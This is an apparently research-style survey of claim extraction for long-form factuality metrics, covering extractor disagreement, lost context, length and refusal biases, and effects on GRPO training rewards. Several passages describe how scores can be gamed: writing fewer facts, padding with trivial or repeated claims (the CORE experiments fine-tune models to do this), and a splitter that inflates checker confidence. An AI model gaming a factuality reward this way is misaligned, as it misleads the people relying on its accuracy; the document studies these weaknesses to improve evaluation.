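A limit on claims usually restricts how much credit a response can earn, not how many claims are extracted from it. The *K* in F1@K, for instance, caps only recall. When Amatya and colleagues retrained one model against a score with *K* = 100, its responses yielded from 1 to 253 claims each.

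### Coherence, coverage and atomicity

Wanner and colleagues judge a list of claims by its coherence (it contains only what the text states), coverage (it contains everything the text states), and atomicity (each claim carries as little information as possible). Their example is the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was actually an English mathematician and philosopher who also worked as an engineer, so we can easily work out the factual precision that a perfect scorer would give each list.

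| List | What it says Babbage was | True claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low coverage | a mathematician | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| Low coherence | a mathematician; a philosopher; an engineer; a dancer; a food critic; French | 3 of 6 | 1/2 |
| Low atomicity | a French mathematician; a philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| High on all three | a mathematician; a philosopher; a food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 1/2 |

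The incoherent list happens to get the same score as the good one because the extractor invented one true claim and one false one. A plausible factuality score is therefore not evidence that the extraction went well.

Atomicity, unlike coherence and coverage, has no natural maximum. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into one claim per state. Those claims could be split again, into "California has implemented a ban" and eventually "California exists". They also cite earlier work in which smaller claims didn't consistently improve fact-checking, and they leave atomicity out of their criteria. Wanner and colleagues instead define where splitting should end, borrowing from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and a related theory of sentence meaning. Under their definition, a claim may state one property of a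 person, thing or event, or one relation between two of them, and existence doesn't count as a property. Their extractor was given examples that follow this rule, but it still didn't split sentences fully. Given a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, none of the methods they compared produced the bare claim that he had died or split the date into day, month and year.

To compare extractors, Wanner and colleagues count the claims per passage that the original sentence supports, and call the average DecompScore. It ranged from 20.0 for the coarsest prompt to 42.3 for their own. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, points out that an extractor could get a very high DecompScore by paraphrasing the same claims over and over. Huang replaces the count with three measures. Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims together support the original text, and correctness is the share of claims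 that the original supports. The third, semantic entropy, groups claims into clusters when one implies the other, and computes

$$-\sum_C P(C)\log P(C),$$

where $P(C)$ is the share of claims in cluster $C$. Four distinct claims have an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. If the extractor then paraphrases one of them four more times, DecompScore doubles from 4 to 8, whereas the entropy falls to 1.07. Entropy still rises with the number of distinct claims, so the measure continues to favour fine cuts.

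### Invented, missing and repeated claims

Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors, all using the same GPT-4o model, on BingCheck, a set of 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They built one of the extractors, Claimify. Another, DnD, splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

| Extractor | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable information covered | Sentences without a factual claim that it left alone |
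|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |

About 3,000 of DnD's claims don't follow from the answers. VeriScore produces very few such claims, but it misses 44% of the verifiable information. SAFE and DnD have no instructions for handling sentences without facts, so they extract claims from nearly all of these sentences. Each of those claims adds to the denominator of factual precision.

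People also disagree about what counts as a factual claim. When three annotators labelled the BingCheck sentences, their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 after practice and discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two annotators both independently judged that 24 of 300 claims from VeriScore weren't claims.

Invented claims are the easiest of these errors to repair. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against its source sentence and discarding those the sentence doesn't support. This check removed about 4 claims per biography from PredPatt's lists and 1.2 of the 43.5 claims per biography from their own extractor. It can't restore anything the extractor left out.

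An extractor can also correct the text by accident. In Huang's example, the extractor replaces a wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty with the right one, and the scorer then approves a claim that the text never made. To prevent this, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, tell their extractor to copy claims word for word, but the copied claims keep their pronouns.

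Extracted claims repeat one another partly because the examples in the prompt do. For the Nash sentence, FActScore's prompt produced claims that each added a little to an earlier one, much as SAFE's extractor did with Longwood House. Wanner and colleagues trace this pattern to the worked examples in the prompt. If the repeated part is wrong, one mistake makes several claims false.

### How much the lists vary

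As the two runs by Amatya and colleagues showed, the same extractor often returns a different list the second time. In the same October 2026 study, they also repeated an entire evaluation of one model on 64 prompts, including the searches and verdicts. The model's F1@100 changed by 1.51 points, with a confidence interval from −2.05 to 5.04. That interval includes the 2.72 points by which a trained model first seemed to beat its base. When they scored both models in one session on the same 190 prompts, the gain was 2.68 points, with an interval from 1.28 to 4.15, so pairing the comparison reduced the noise enough to detect the gain. A reward computed during training contains the same kind of noise, because each sampled answer usually gets only one extraction.

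Different extractors disagree far more. Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) compared three on the same kind of text, reviews from two machine-learning conferences, in *Peerify*, a system that checks whether a manuscript supports its reviewers' statements. A prompted Gemma model produced 2,464 candidate claims, a prompted Qwen model 923, and Fenice, an extractor they describe as based on grammatical analysis, 739. Gemma found 76% of the claims in a reference list from a stronger model, Qwen 59% and Fenice 54%.

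The number of claims an extractor produces is a poor measure of how small those claims are. Gemma produced 2.7 times as many claims as Qwen, but only 38% of them contained exactly one assertion, compared with 45% of Qwen's. Even when two extractors are both described as producing "atomic claims", their outputs may differ in length, overlap and coverage.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues chose Qwen partly because a missing claim only reduces coverage, while a badly formed one makes a verdict unreliable. That makes sense for a benchmark, but missing claims are more worrying in a reward, because the omitted claim may be the false one.

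### What a claim loses on its own

Suppose an article says that, on a podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. An extractor returns "John Smith supports government regulations", which reads well and names its subject but omits the context of electric vehicles. If Smith has opposed regulation of healthcare or AI, a fact-checker may find that evidence and mark the claim false, even though the article was right.

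Metropolitansky and Larson use this example to argue that nobody can tell by reading a claim whether it has enough context. They test whether more context would change the verdict. For each claim, they write a second version with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both, and compare the verdicts. With four extractors and two search engines, the two versions received different verdicts for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims.

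In another 7% to 10% of cases, both versions had support, but the evidence for the short claim didn't support the full one. In an adapted example, a text describes a Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the extractor returns "Miller has been described as an architect". The search finds an architect named John Miller who designs buildings, so the claim passes on evidence about a different person.

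The same confusion can run through a whole biography. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat for the life of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The model gave the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the football figure's death year, 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim for one of the two men, so the text gets a FActScore of 100% even though the man it describes never existed.

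Chiang and Lee chose conditions that make this error likely. They collected 500 names that each belong to 4.6 people on average, and gave the models search results that could mix those people up. Their replacement metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia entry that best fits the group, and checks the whole group against that entry alone. A biography of "John Hemming" that mixed three men scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore. When human annotators applied D-FActScore to the output of two open models, the scores were 8% to 16% lower than the FActScore results.

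Extracted claims include names but often omit the order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the outing is placed first, the same events suggest that it provoked the violence, even though each statement is still true.

The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 such cases, built from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model breaks each summary into events, and a program shuffles them by a controlled amount. The model then writes a new story from the shuffled events, which it receives one at a time with the instruction that each happened after everything so far. Annotators checked 200 of these stories and found that the meaning had changed in at least 96% at every level of difficulty, while the events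 themselves were almost always intact.

The table gives each evaluator's AUC, the chance in percent that it scores a true summary above a false one. Guessing earns 50.

| What the evaluator judges | AUC |
|---|---|
| Atomic claims (FActScore) | 50.45 |
| Sentences (three methods) | 51.62 to 56.63 |
| The whole text (GPT-4o mini) | 64.23 |
| Claims and their order (DoveScore) | 65.25 |

FActScore and the whole-text judge both used GPT-4o mini, so the gap of almost 14 points comes from how they used it. Whole-text judging may well improve with models stronger than GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024. Checking each claim independently can't improve in the same way, because if the claims don't mention the order, even a perfect scorer would mark them all correct.

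DoveScore is the reply that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates claims about events from claims that merely describe, and computes

$$\alpha\,S_E\,S_{EO}+(1-\alpha)\,S_D,$$

where $S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of correct event claims and correct descriptions, $\alpha$ is the share of all claims that are events, and $S_{EO}$ falls from 1 to 0 as more pairs of events appear in the wrong order. Take a story with eight event claims and two descriptions, all true, and 30% of the pairs of events out of order. FActScore gives it 1, and DoveScore gives it 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.76. The method still distinguishes truth from lies only slightly better than the whole-text judge does, and on the subtlest lies the best whole-text judge was ahead, with 59.24 against 57.87. It also covers only one relation among many. To check every relation between 40 claims, a scorer would have to look at 780 pairs.

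### Putting the context back

The more common remedy is decontextualisation, which adds the context a reader needs to understand each claim on its own. Gunjal and Durrett proposed in 2024 that the ideal unit is a "molecular fact", a claim with just enough context to stand alone. Their method uses one prompt to list the ambiguities in a sentence, such as a name that several people share, and another to rewrite the sentence to resolve them. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this forces the model to resolve every ambiguity, and to do so from its own knowledge instead of the text, which can introduce errors.

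Added context also changes what the scorer checks. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, show this with a false sentence about the film-maker Quentin Tarantino: "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Plain extraction gives three claims: he was a director (true), he was influential (true), and he worked in 1930s cinema (false). Precision is 2/3. If the extractor then adds context to each claim, "1930s" ends up in all three and precision drops to 0. If it instead adds context to the sentence before splitting it, a fourth claim appears, "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", and precision rises to 3/4. The extractor can produce that fourth claim again for every sentence of the biography.

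DnDScore keeps two versions of each claim, the small claim and its decontextualised form. The DnD prompt produces both in one model call, where separate steps would need two. The scorer receives both versions and the reference document, but must judge only the small claim. This way, a true claim can be accepted even when the context added to it is wrong. In one case, the extractor had given the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera the real name of a different wrestler, so the decontextualised version of "He began his wrestling career" was false. The scorer still accepted the small claim.

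DnDScore, which judges small claims in context, changed about 17% of the verdicts compared with judging the claims alone. Almost all of these changes were from false to true, and only 0.48% of claims went the other way. Many of the changes make sense, since nobody can verify "She has appeared in several television series" without knowing who she is. But these figures don't measure whether the new verdicts are correct, and a more lenient scorer could also produce such a one-sided shift. The context comes from the text being checked, so a false statement in it may lead the scorer to accept another false one.

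Decontextualised claims also overlap more. Wanner and colleagues ran Core, a filter that keeps only distinct and informative claims, on both versions of DnD's output. Of the 36.0 claims per biography in each version, Core kept 22.4 when the claims were small and 19.8 when they were decontextualised. A developer who adds context to make claims checkable therefore needs either such a filter or a scorer that judges only the relevant part of each claim.

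## How much do scores and rankings move when only the unit changes?

Wanner and colleagues measured how the extractor affects scores by changing only the extractor and keeping the texts and the scorer fixed. The texts came from Min and colleagues' data, in which 12 language models each wrote biographies of 500 people. The models are old, and GPT-4 is the strongest of them. Seven extractor set-ups split the biographies into claims, and the same Llama-based checker judged every claim against passages from Wikipedia.

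### Seven claim lists for the same biographies

| Set-up | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples, other instruction | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| PredPatt (grammatical rules) | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
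| FActScore's prompt with fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3% |
| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |

The average score ranges from 24.1% to 35.3%, mostly because of PredPatt. The six set-ups that prompt a language model to split the text score within 2.3 points of one another, and PredPatt scores almost 9 points below the lowest of them. PredPatt tends to produce claims that the text never made, but this explains only part of the gap. When Wanner and colleagues dropped every claim that the source sentence didn't support, PredPatt rose to 27.6%, while the other set-ups scored between 35.6% and 38.0%. The researchers suspect that many of PredPatt's remaining claims are phrased too oddly for an encyclopedia to support, and that its rules miss claims that a sentence only implies.

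Wanner and colleagues try to measure extraction quality with DecompScore, the average number of claims per biography that the source sentence supports. A false claim still counts if the source sentence supports it. They argue that the best extractor gives the most reliable FActScore, and by this measure the best extractor is their own prompt. Yet the WiCE prompt, which has the lowest DecompScore, gives the same average FActScore of 33.0% from fewer than half as many claims.

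That agreement holds only for the average. With their own fine-grained prompt in place of WiCE's, GPT-4's score falls by 3.7 points and ChatGPT's by 3.2, while the score of Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model, rises by 3.8. Seven models gain and five lose, and these changes cancel out in the average. One likely reason for the differences is FActScore's penalty for short outputs. The WiCE prompt finds only about 11 claims in a typical Alpaca biography, compared with 36 in one by GPT-4, so a penalty that depends on the number of claims would mostly affect Alpaca.

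### When the order changes

Changing only the unit changed the order of five of the 66 pairs of models, and the table shows three of them. A reader who wants to know which model is more accurate may not care about a shift of a few points unless it changes the order.

| Pair (FActScore, %) | FActScore's prompt | Fewer examples | WiCE prompt | Own prompt | PredPatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 / ChatGPT | 55.9 / 52.2 | 54.9 / 52.2 | 54.8 / 51.4 | 51.1 / 48.2 | 35.6 / 36.8 |
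| Alpaca 65B / InstructGPT | 46.9 / 43.6 | 47.3 / 43.4 | 42.8 / 43.2 | 44.0 / 40.1 | 36.5 / 31.5 |
| Vicuna 7B / Vicuna 13B | 35.2 / 34.1 | 34.9 / 35.7 | 34.0 / 31.8 | 32.4 / 31.1 | 21.7 / 23.3 |

GPT-4 leads ChatGPT by 2.6 to 4.0 points under all six prompted set-ups, but under PredPatt it falls to third place, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. PredPatt produces a larger share of claims that the source sentences don't support when it splits the stronger models' text (17% for GPT-4 and 20% for ChatGPT) than when it splits Alpaca 65B's (6%). Dropping the unsupported claims puts GPT-4 back ahead of Alpaca 65B, though ChatGPT still leads GPT-4 by 45.1% to 43.8%.

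The same filter removes the other two reversals in the table. Alpaca 65B then leads InstructGPT, and Vicuna 13B leads Vicuna 7B, under every set-up. Before filtering, cutting the fixed examples in FActScore's prompt from seven to one swapped the two Vicuna models, but their scores were only about a point apart, so the swap may be noise. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, a pair the table leaves out, also change places. Before filtering, Alpaca 7B leads under every set-up except the WiCE prompt, where Vicuna 7B is ahead by 0.3 points. After filtering, Vicuna 7B leads under every set-up except PredPatt.

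Two sets of scores can correlate highly and still rank a pair of models in a different order. In Min and colleagues' original figures, which relied on an older OpenAI model for extraction, ChatGPT scored 60.4% and GPT-4 scored 59.9%. When Wanner and colleagues repeated the procedure with a newer extraction model, GPT-4 led by 3.7 points, although the two sets of scores correlate at 0.98 across the 12 models. The extractor may not be the only cause, because Wanner and colleagues also scored refusals like any other text.

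### The size of claim that suits a checker

Changing the unit changes what the checker has to judge, and checkers differ in the size of claim they handle best. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tested this by building claims of known size. They took single facts that annotators had extracted for FActScore and merged them in pairs, then kept doubling the size up to claims with 16 facts. They also split single facts into partly empty statements, such as "String exists" from a fact about a poetry collection called *The String*. They measure size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts and call it atomicity, so a higher atomicity means a larger claim, the reverse of Wanner and colleagues' usage.

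Lu and colleagues measured each checker's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". Confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.88. With retrieved evidence, confidence peaked at one fact per claim for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, two for an older Llama model, and four for a T5 model trained for fact-checking. The older Llama had the same kind of instruction training as the checker in Wanner and colleagues' experiment. That checker may therefore not have been most accurate on the experiment's finest claims.

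Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the size. For each claim, the network decides whether a language model should split it in two, and its reward is the resulting change in the checker's confidence. On claims from the search assistant Perplexity that contained two or four facts, the network raised accuracy by an average of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with four fixed prompts. Other work, including *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), also trains the splitter.

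The abstract reports this gain as an average across datasets, but it holds only for the Perplexity claims. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence also rose, and Lu and colleagues describe the improvement in accuracy as negligible. But in their detailed results, averaged in the same way, accuracy on ChatGPT's claims with two or four facts fell by about 0.11.

The fixed prompts' scores suggest why. In these tests, a claim counts as true only if all its pieces pass. Several fixed prompts scored exactly 0.392 on Perplexity's four-fact claims and 0.835 on ChatGPT's. A checker that rejected every claim would get these scores if 39.2% of the Perplexity claims and 83.5% of the ChatGPT claims were false. A splitter that makes the checker accept more claims would then gain accuracy on Perplexity's mostly true claims and lose it on ChatGPT's mostly false ones. In that case, the network learned to make the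 checker more confident without making it better at telling true from false. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the network can over-optimise confidence, which they attribute to the checker's limited ability.

### When splitting helps a checker and when it hurts

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compares checking a text whole with checking it in pieces. Its pipeline finds evidence for each piece, has a checker score the piece, and accepts the text if the harmonic mean of the scores is above 0.5. The checkers were AlignScore and MiniCheck, two models built to judge whether evidence supports a claim, and a prompted GPT-4o mini. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, which averages the accuracy on supported and unsupported texts, so random guessing would score about 50.

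| Texts | Checker | Whole text | VeriScore's extractor | FActScore's extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short claims from Wikipedia (WiCE) | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Short claims from Wikipedia (WiCE) | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

On the same Wikipedia claims, FActScore's finer splitting helped the weak AlignScore a little but lowered MiniCheck's score by 9 points. On the ChatGPT answers, splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 score from 48 to about 68 with all three extractors that Hu, Long and Wang tested, but changed its balanced accuracy by about 2 points at most. Splitting seems mainly to have changed how often the pipeline accepted an answer, with little effect on how well it told good answers from bad.

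Hu, Long and Wang explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, where $k_o$ is the complexity of the original and $k_d$ that of its pieces. Let $e_r$ be the chance that bad search results spoil one check, and $E$ the combined chance that splitting and the extra searches spoil the result. Splitting then changes accuracy by

$$A(k_d)(1-E)-A(k_o)(1-e_r).$$

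Suppose that $e_r$ is 0.05 and $E$ is 0.15. A weak checker that is 70% accurate on whole texts and 85% accurate on pieces improves from 0.67 to 0.72. A strong checker whose accuracy rises from 90% to 95% drops from 0.86 to 0.81, because its gain from easier pieces is too small to offset the added noise. Hu, Long and Wang didn't measure $E$ or $e_r$, so the formula is a way to think about the results and doesn't predict them.

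They also tested the idea directly by building texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and having GPT-4o split each into an exact number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences. Factuality metrics split text much more finely. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 claims per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT.

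Poor splits caused some of the drop. Hu, Long and Wang had the model look for errors in its claim list and rewrite it. On the ChatGPT answers, with GPT-4o mini as the checker, this raised the score for FActScore's extractor from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.3 for whole texts.

Other comparisons fit the trade-off. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker, reports that splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. For claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting improved macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, by 31.6%. About 18 months later, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting such claims into yes/no questions worsened results for a system that samples several lines of reasoning. Some questions drew the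 model towards side issues, and the sampled reasoning already covered different aspects of the claim.

The effect of splitting a claim also depends on the evidence supplied with each piece. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each piece had its own evidence, but the gain disappeared when every piece had the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, adding noisy pieces without their own evidence lowered macro-F1 by 0.07.

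### Whole texts, sentences and triplets

Older checkers often needed small units because their training data consisted of pairs of sentences. In *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), such a model received a whole document and a whole summary whose last sentence was wrong, and gave a probability of 0.91 that the document supported the summary. When the same model compared every summary sentence with every document sentence and kept the best match for each summary sentence, the three summary sentences scored 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which exposed the error. A version that learned how to combine the sentence scores reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six datasets, 5 points above earlier methods.

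The aggregation rule still matters. The mean of the three scores is 0.67, and deleting the last sentence would raise it to 0.985.

*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) compared four units on 2,100 responses from seven language models. Its own unit is the triplet, a claim in the form (subject, relation, object), such as ("Optimus", "under development by", "Tesla, Inc."). Seven checkers labelled each unit as supported, contradicted or neither, and each response took the worst label among its units. The table shows macro-F1 for four of the checkers and the mean of all seven.

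| Checker | Whole response | Sentence | Short claim | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-NLI | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| Mean of seven | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

Smaller units were not always better. Short claims of the kind FActScore extracts did worse than whole sentences with every checker. Hu, Ru and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between claims. Triplets are about as small, but they did best with six of the seven checkers. Switching from whole responses to triplets raised GPT-4's score by only 3 points, while RoBERTa-NLI and AlignScore gained 10 or more.

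Claude 2 lost more than 5. It tended to rely on its own knowledge instead of the reference, and it marked 1,830 of 2,622 triplets as contradicted when the reference neither supported nor contradicted them. Since one contradicted piece makes the whole response count as contradicted, a checker that makes this error does worse as the number of pieces grows.

The comparison probably favours triplets, because human annotators labelled triplets and each response's correct label is derived from those labels. The test also may not reveal one weakness of triplets, which is that the format has no obvious place for a date. As Hu, Ru and colleagues point out, (Trump, president of, US) was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

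### Changing K while the claims stay the same

Even an identical list of claims can earn different F1@K scores, because *K*, the number of supported claims that earns full recall, often depends on which models the evaluator compares. Besides the untrained Llama model, Amatya and colleagues rescored versions of it trained with five factuality methods. These are three of the six models on biographies:

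| Model | K = 5 | K = 14 | K = 20 | K = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.331 |
| Trained on the reward of Chen and colleagues | 0.464 | 0.430 | 0.399 | 0.347 |
| Trained with FAITH, answers in a few words | 0.164 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.034 |

Llama's score moves by 0.11, about five times the gap between it and the best trained model at *K* = 5. The six models rank in the same order on biographies at every *K*. On a second set of prompts, only two models with almost equal scores change places.

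Conclusions can change even when the ranking doesn't. Amatya and colleagues fixed *K* at 20 for biographies. Adding one more training run to the pool would have raised *K* to 23, and at 23 the only significant gain of the model trained on Chen and colleagues' reward is no longer significant. The effect of *K* also depends on answer length. Between the smallest and largest *K*, Llama's score falls by a quarter and FAITH's by four-fifths.

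The choice of evidence can affect scores and rankings more than the extractor or *K* does. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every model that answered at length. Two trained models also went from scoring below the untrained model to scoring above it.

### What a shift does to training

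Many training methods don't use the reward's absolute level. GRPO, for example, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and rates each answer relative to the others:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a different extractor lowers every reward in the group by 0.1, the mean also falls by 0.1 and every $A_i$ stays the same. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels a change of scale, such as halving every reward.

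When changing the extractor reorders the answers, the change affects training. For example, if three answers score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with one extractor but 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5 with another, training makes the third answer more likely with the first extractor and less likely with the second.

Wanner and colleagues' results give some reason to expect such reversals, since changing the extractor shifted different models' scores by different amounts. They compared averages over 500 biographies, so their data can't show how common reversals would be in training. Answers within a group all come from one policy and probably differ less in style than GPT-4's and Alpaca's do, which should make the shift more uniform across answers. But the answers also differ less in true quality, and a single answer's score is much noisier than an average over 500, so a smaller disturbance can change their order.

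Even a constant shift matters if it affects only some of the answers in a group. Some rewards give a fixed score for declining to answer, whatever the extractor. If that score were 0.3, an average biography would score higher than a refusal with FActScore's prompt (0.353) but lower with PredPatt (0.241). The choice of extractor would then determine whether the same policy learned to answer or to refuse, even though its biographies were equally accurate.

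## Which lengths and writing styles do claim-based scores favour?

Two equally well-informed writers can get different scores from the same extractor and scorer because one stops sooner, repeats a safe fact, uses a list or hedges. These biases affect the scores of finished texts, before anyone trains a model on those scores.

### Stopping early

Factual precision rewards a writer for saying little:

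- "Ada Lovelace was a mathematician." One claim, precision 1.
- "Ada Lovelace was a mathematician who worked with Charles Babbage and died in Paris." Three claims, precision 2/3.

The second answer contains more true information but gets the lower score. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model can raise its FActScore by writing fewer facts. They also found that precision drops towards the end of a biography for all three systems whose output they annotated by hand. They suggested that this happens because biographies open with facts that are common in training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) confirmed that longer responses have lower precision, but attributes the drop mainly to "facts exhaustion", in which the model runs out of things it knows well, and less to errors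 that build on each other.

Long answers do have lower precision. The bias comes from using precision as the only measure of quality, because it doesn't account for how many facts an answer contains. In Min and colleagues' data, Vicuna 13B and Alpaca 13B had nearly the same precision (40.7% and 40.3%), although Vicuna wrote 51 facts per biography and Alpaca wrote 17.

To discourage very short answers, Min (2023) built a length penalty into FActScore's released code. An answer with $n$ claims and precision $P$ scores

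$$\begin{cases}P\,e^{\,1-\gamma/n} & \text{if } n\le\gamma,\\ P & \text{if } n>\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The default $\gamma$ is 10, which Min equates with about two sentences. An answer with nine claims keeps 89% of its precision, one with five keeps 37%, and one with two keeps 2%. At ten claims the penalty disappears and the score equals precision, so a cautious writer does best with about ten safe claims instead of one. Because $n$ counts claims, the penalty also depends on the extractor. If a finer extractor splits five true claims into ten, the score rises from 0.37 to 1.

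Min expects the length penalty to change rankings only when some system always answers very briefly. FAITH is such a system, answering in a few words that contain 0.6 claims on average. Amatya and colleagues measured precision without a length penalty, and FAITH scored highest of their six models on biographies, with 0.374 against 0.351 for the untrained Llama.

FAITH scored lowest on F1@K, which adds a recall term, at 0.037. F1@K favours more claims until *K* of them are supported, and it can even favour guessing. The formula implies that, below *K* supported claims, one more claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Untrained Llama's biographies averaged 0.37, and at that score even a guess with a 20% chance of being supported raises the expected score. Under plain precision, the guess would have to be at least as reliable as the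 rest of the answer. Roughly the same condition applies to F1@K once the answer has *K* supported claims, because recall can't rise any further.

### Answers without claims

An answer with no claims has a precision of zero divided by zero, so evaluators have to choose how to score it. FActScore's code leaves such answers out of the average, while Amatya and colleagues count them as 0. On Alpaca-Fact, a set of instructions that ask for facts, leaving them out raises FAITH's precision from 0.101 to 0.781. These figures imply that only about 13% of FAITH's answers, or 32 of 248, contained any claims. FAITH comes last by a wide margin when answers without claims count as 0, but leaving them out would put it well above the best other model's 0.624. The other models' scores would rise too, but probably not by much, since they answer at length.

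Refusals raise the same problem. FActScore averages only over the prompts that a model answers, and ChatGPT's narrow lead over GPT-4 in Min and colleagues' original figures depends on excluding refusals. ChatGPT answered 84.2% of the prompts and GPT-4 88.2%. If each refusal counted as 0, GPT-4 would lead by 52.8% to 50.9%. Vicuna 13B, which declined almost a quarter of the prompts, would fall nine points behind Alpaca 13B, which never declined. Leaving refusals out favours a model that declines the hard prompts, but counting them as 0 gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as an entirely false biography.

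The code also has an optional detector that identifies refusals by their wording. It treats an answer as a refusal if it begins with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more" anywhere, so it would misclassify a biography of a mayor who promised to provide more housing. Another rule counts no claims from sentences that begin with the letters "Sure". This is meant to skip openings such as "Sure, here is a biography", but it also skips sentences such as "Surendranath Banerjee was born in Calcutta."

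### Easy and repeated claims

A claim that nobody could get wrong raises precision whenever the rest of the text contains an error:

- "Lovelace was a mathematician. She died in Paris." One of two claims is true, precision 1/2.
- "Lovelace was a mathematician. She was a person. She had a name. She died in Paris." Three of four are true, precision 3/4.

Paraphrasing the first fact would work just as well. FActScore's code usually drops exact duplicates among the claims from a single sentence, but it doesn't compare claims across sentences or detect paraphrases.

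Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a writer could gain this way in *CORE*. They wrote trivial and repetitive sample texts about five people. The trivial texts made statements such as "Adil Rami can move", and the repetitive ones restated a single fact, in one case an actor's nationality in twenty different ways. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to generate many more texts of both kinds. Then they fine-tuned that model, and separately the much weaker GPT-2, to write such texts in response to an ordinary request for a biography.

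Their remedy, Core, keeps only distinct and informative claims. Each table cell gives the precision of Mistral's text, in percent, before and after Core filters the claims.

| Subject and metric | Ordinary text | Trivial text | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, FActScore with Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 |
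| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Places, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

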